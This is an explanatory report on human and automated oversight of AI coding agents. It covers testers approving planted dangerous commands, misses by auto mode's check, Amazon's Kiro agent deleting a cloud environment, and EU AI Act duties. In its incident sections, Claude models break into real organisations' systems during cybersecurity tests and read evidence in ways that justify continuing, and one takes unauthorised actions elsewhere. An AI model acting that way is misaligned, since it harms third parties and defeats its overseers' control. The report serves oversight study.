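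To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, researchers have to know which request is dangerous. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

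Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Auto mode's check blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the check to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. People caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. This suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to recognise, so asking a person to approve every command that passes the check adds little protection.

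Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness and habit could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have worked faster and read less from the start.

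The testers also had less reason to be careful than most users, because they were working in a test environment where losing a file would not have harmed them. A programmer might look harder at a command that could destroy a year of work. The study shows that professionals can approve a clearly dangerous command when the prompt looks like all the others, but it does not show that ordinary users miss 86 per cent of dangerous commands.

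Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product. From 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another mode. In late October, the company announced that it would make the same change in most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic benefits when its agents work for longer without interruption, and it reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. This does not make the results wrong, but the choice of commands matters a great deal, because a check will do well on the kinds of danger its designers had in mind.

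The check scored slightly lower on an earlier set of 52 actions from real work at Anthropic, in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It missed 17 per cent of these, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The company calls auto mode a clear improvement on bypassing all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

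Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. An AI model judged that 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems had flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would have had the higher rate of harm overall. People also choose their own mode, and may choose differently for risky work.

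### Wider permissions than expected

Agents have limits besides permission prompts, and people can be wrong about those too. In December 2025, an Amazon service that lets cloud customers track their spending went down in one region in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption, according to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

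Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, but that the engineer had been using a role (a set of access rights that a person or program can use) with "broader permissions than expected".

Amazon's account doesn't make clear whether Kiro asked for permission before it deleted anything. If it did, someone approved the action without foreseeing the result. If someone had turned the prompts off, Kiro's default of asking first made no difference. Either way, the remaining protection was the engineer's access rights, which were broader than people at Amazon had expected.

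The Decoder reports that Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence, saying the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. A person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but people rarely use access rights they don't know they have. An agent trying to fix a problem may try anything its account allows, so a mistake in the access settings is more likely to cause damage when an agent uses the account than when a person does.

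Amazon says the event was extremely limited and brought no inquiries from customers. It has since required a second person to review access to production systems, which customers rely on. This requirement is useful because it does not depend on one engineer's understanding of the permissions. But if reviewers receive many routine requests, they may start approving them by habit too.

### Simulations connected to the internet

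The operators of some Anthropic tests were wrong about where the agent was working. The tests measure how well a model can break into computer systems, and are supposed to run in a sealed environment with fictional targets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

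A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew this until late July. Anthropic had mistakenly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had written that their targets were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded in September that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. To test this, researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw.

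| Model | What it did in the incident | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated and continued | Stronger signs that the targets were real made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise | It continued much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack |
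| An internal research model | Stopped once it realised that the target was real | It usually continued |

Separate copies of Mythos 5 that looked at individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the history of the task, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The false statement in Anthropic's instructions therefore does not fully explain what the model did, because the model had enough information to doubt it. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written about them. The experiments with hints had already shown that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer.

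The operators' mistake and the models' misconduct need different remedies. If the machines had been offline, as everyone intended, the models could not have harmed any real organisation, however recklessly they behaved. Even with the open connection, they would have done much less harm by stopping at the first good evidence that their targets were real. The models can also misbehave when the operators are right about the connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

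The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and nobody was approving each action. Permission prompts might not have helped much, because the task was to break into the target, and a reviewer who believed the target was fictional would have had good reason to approve the attempt. Anthropic found that auto mode's check would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in detail.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Most of the duties discussed here fall on the provider, the company that puts a system on the market. The Act uses "deployer" for any organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a hospital or an employer.

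Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply clear instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the arrangements for human oversight.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text published by the European Commission, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limitations, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to reject an output and stop the system.

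These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

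In general, a system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software for sorting job applications as an example, so an agent that does this would probably count as high-risk. An ordinary coding agent would not, even though it can delete files. The evidence from Claude Code therefore helps us judge how such duties might work, but it does not show that anyone would be breaking them.

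Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, and these results suggest that regulators should not treat such approvals as proof of effective oversight. A provider could show that a person had approved every action even if that person had read almost none of the prompts. Anthropic argued in February that requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but its experiment supports it.

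The duty to keep people aware of automation bias has a similar weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard the duty would be to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An on-screen warning might make reviewers aware of the bias without making the hundredth prompt easier to judge. Regulators would learn more by asking how many planted errors reviewers catch in realistic conditions, including after a long series of routine requests.

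The provider's instructions also cannot cover everything an overseer needs to know. A manual could explain how broad a Python rule is, but an Amazon engineer could not have learned from Kiro's manual which access rights a particular role had. The organisation using the agent has to check those rights, and the agent's screen could help by listing what its current account can change.

A provider could also use an automated check to decide which actions a person should review. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the rates in Anthropic's earlier tests, the check would flag about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 of the harmless ones. If the agent asked a person only about those 48, roughly one prompt in six would be about a dangerous action, instead of one in 1,000. The reviewer would have much more reason to read each prompt, and the time to do it, but would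 never see the other two dangerous actions.
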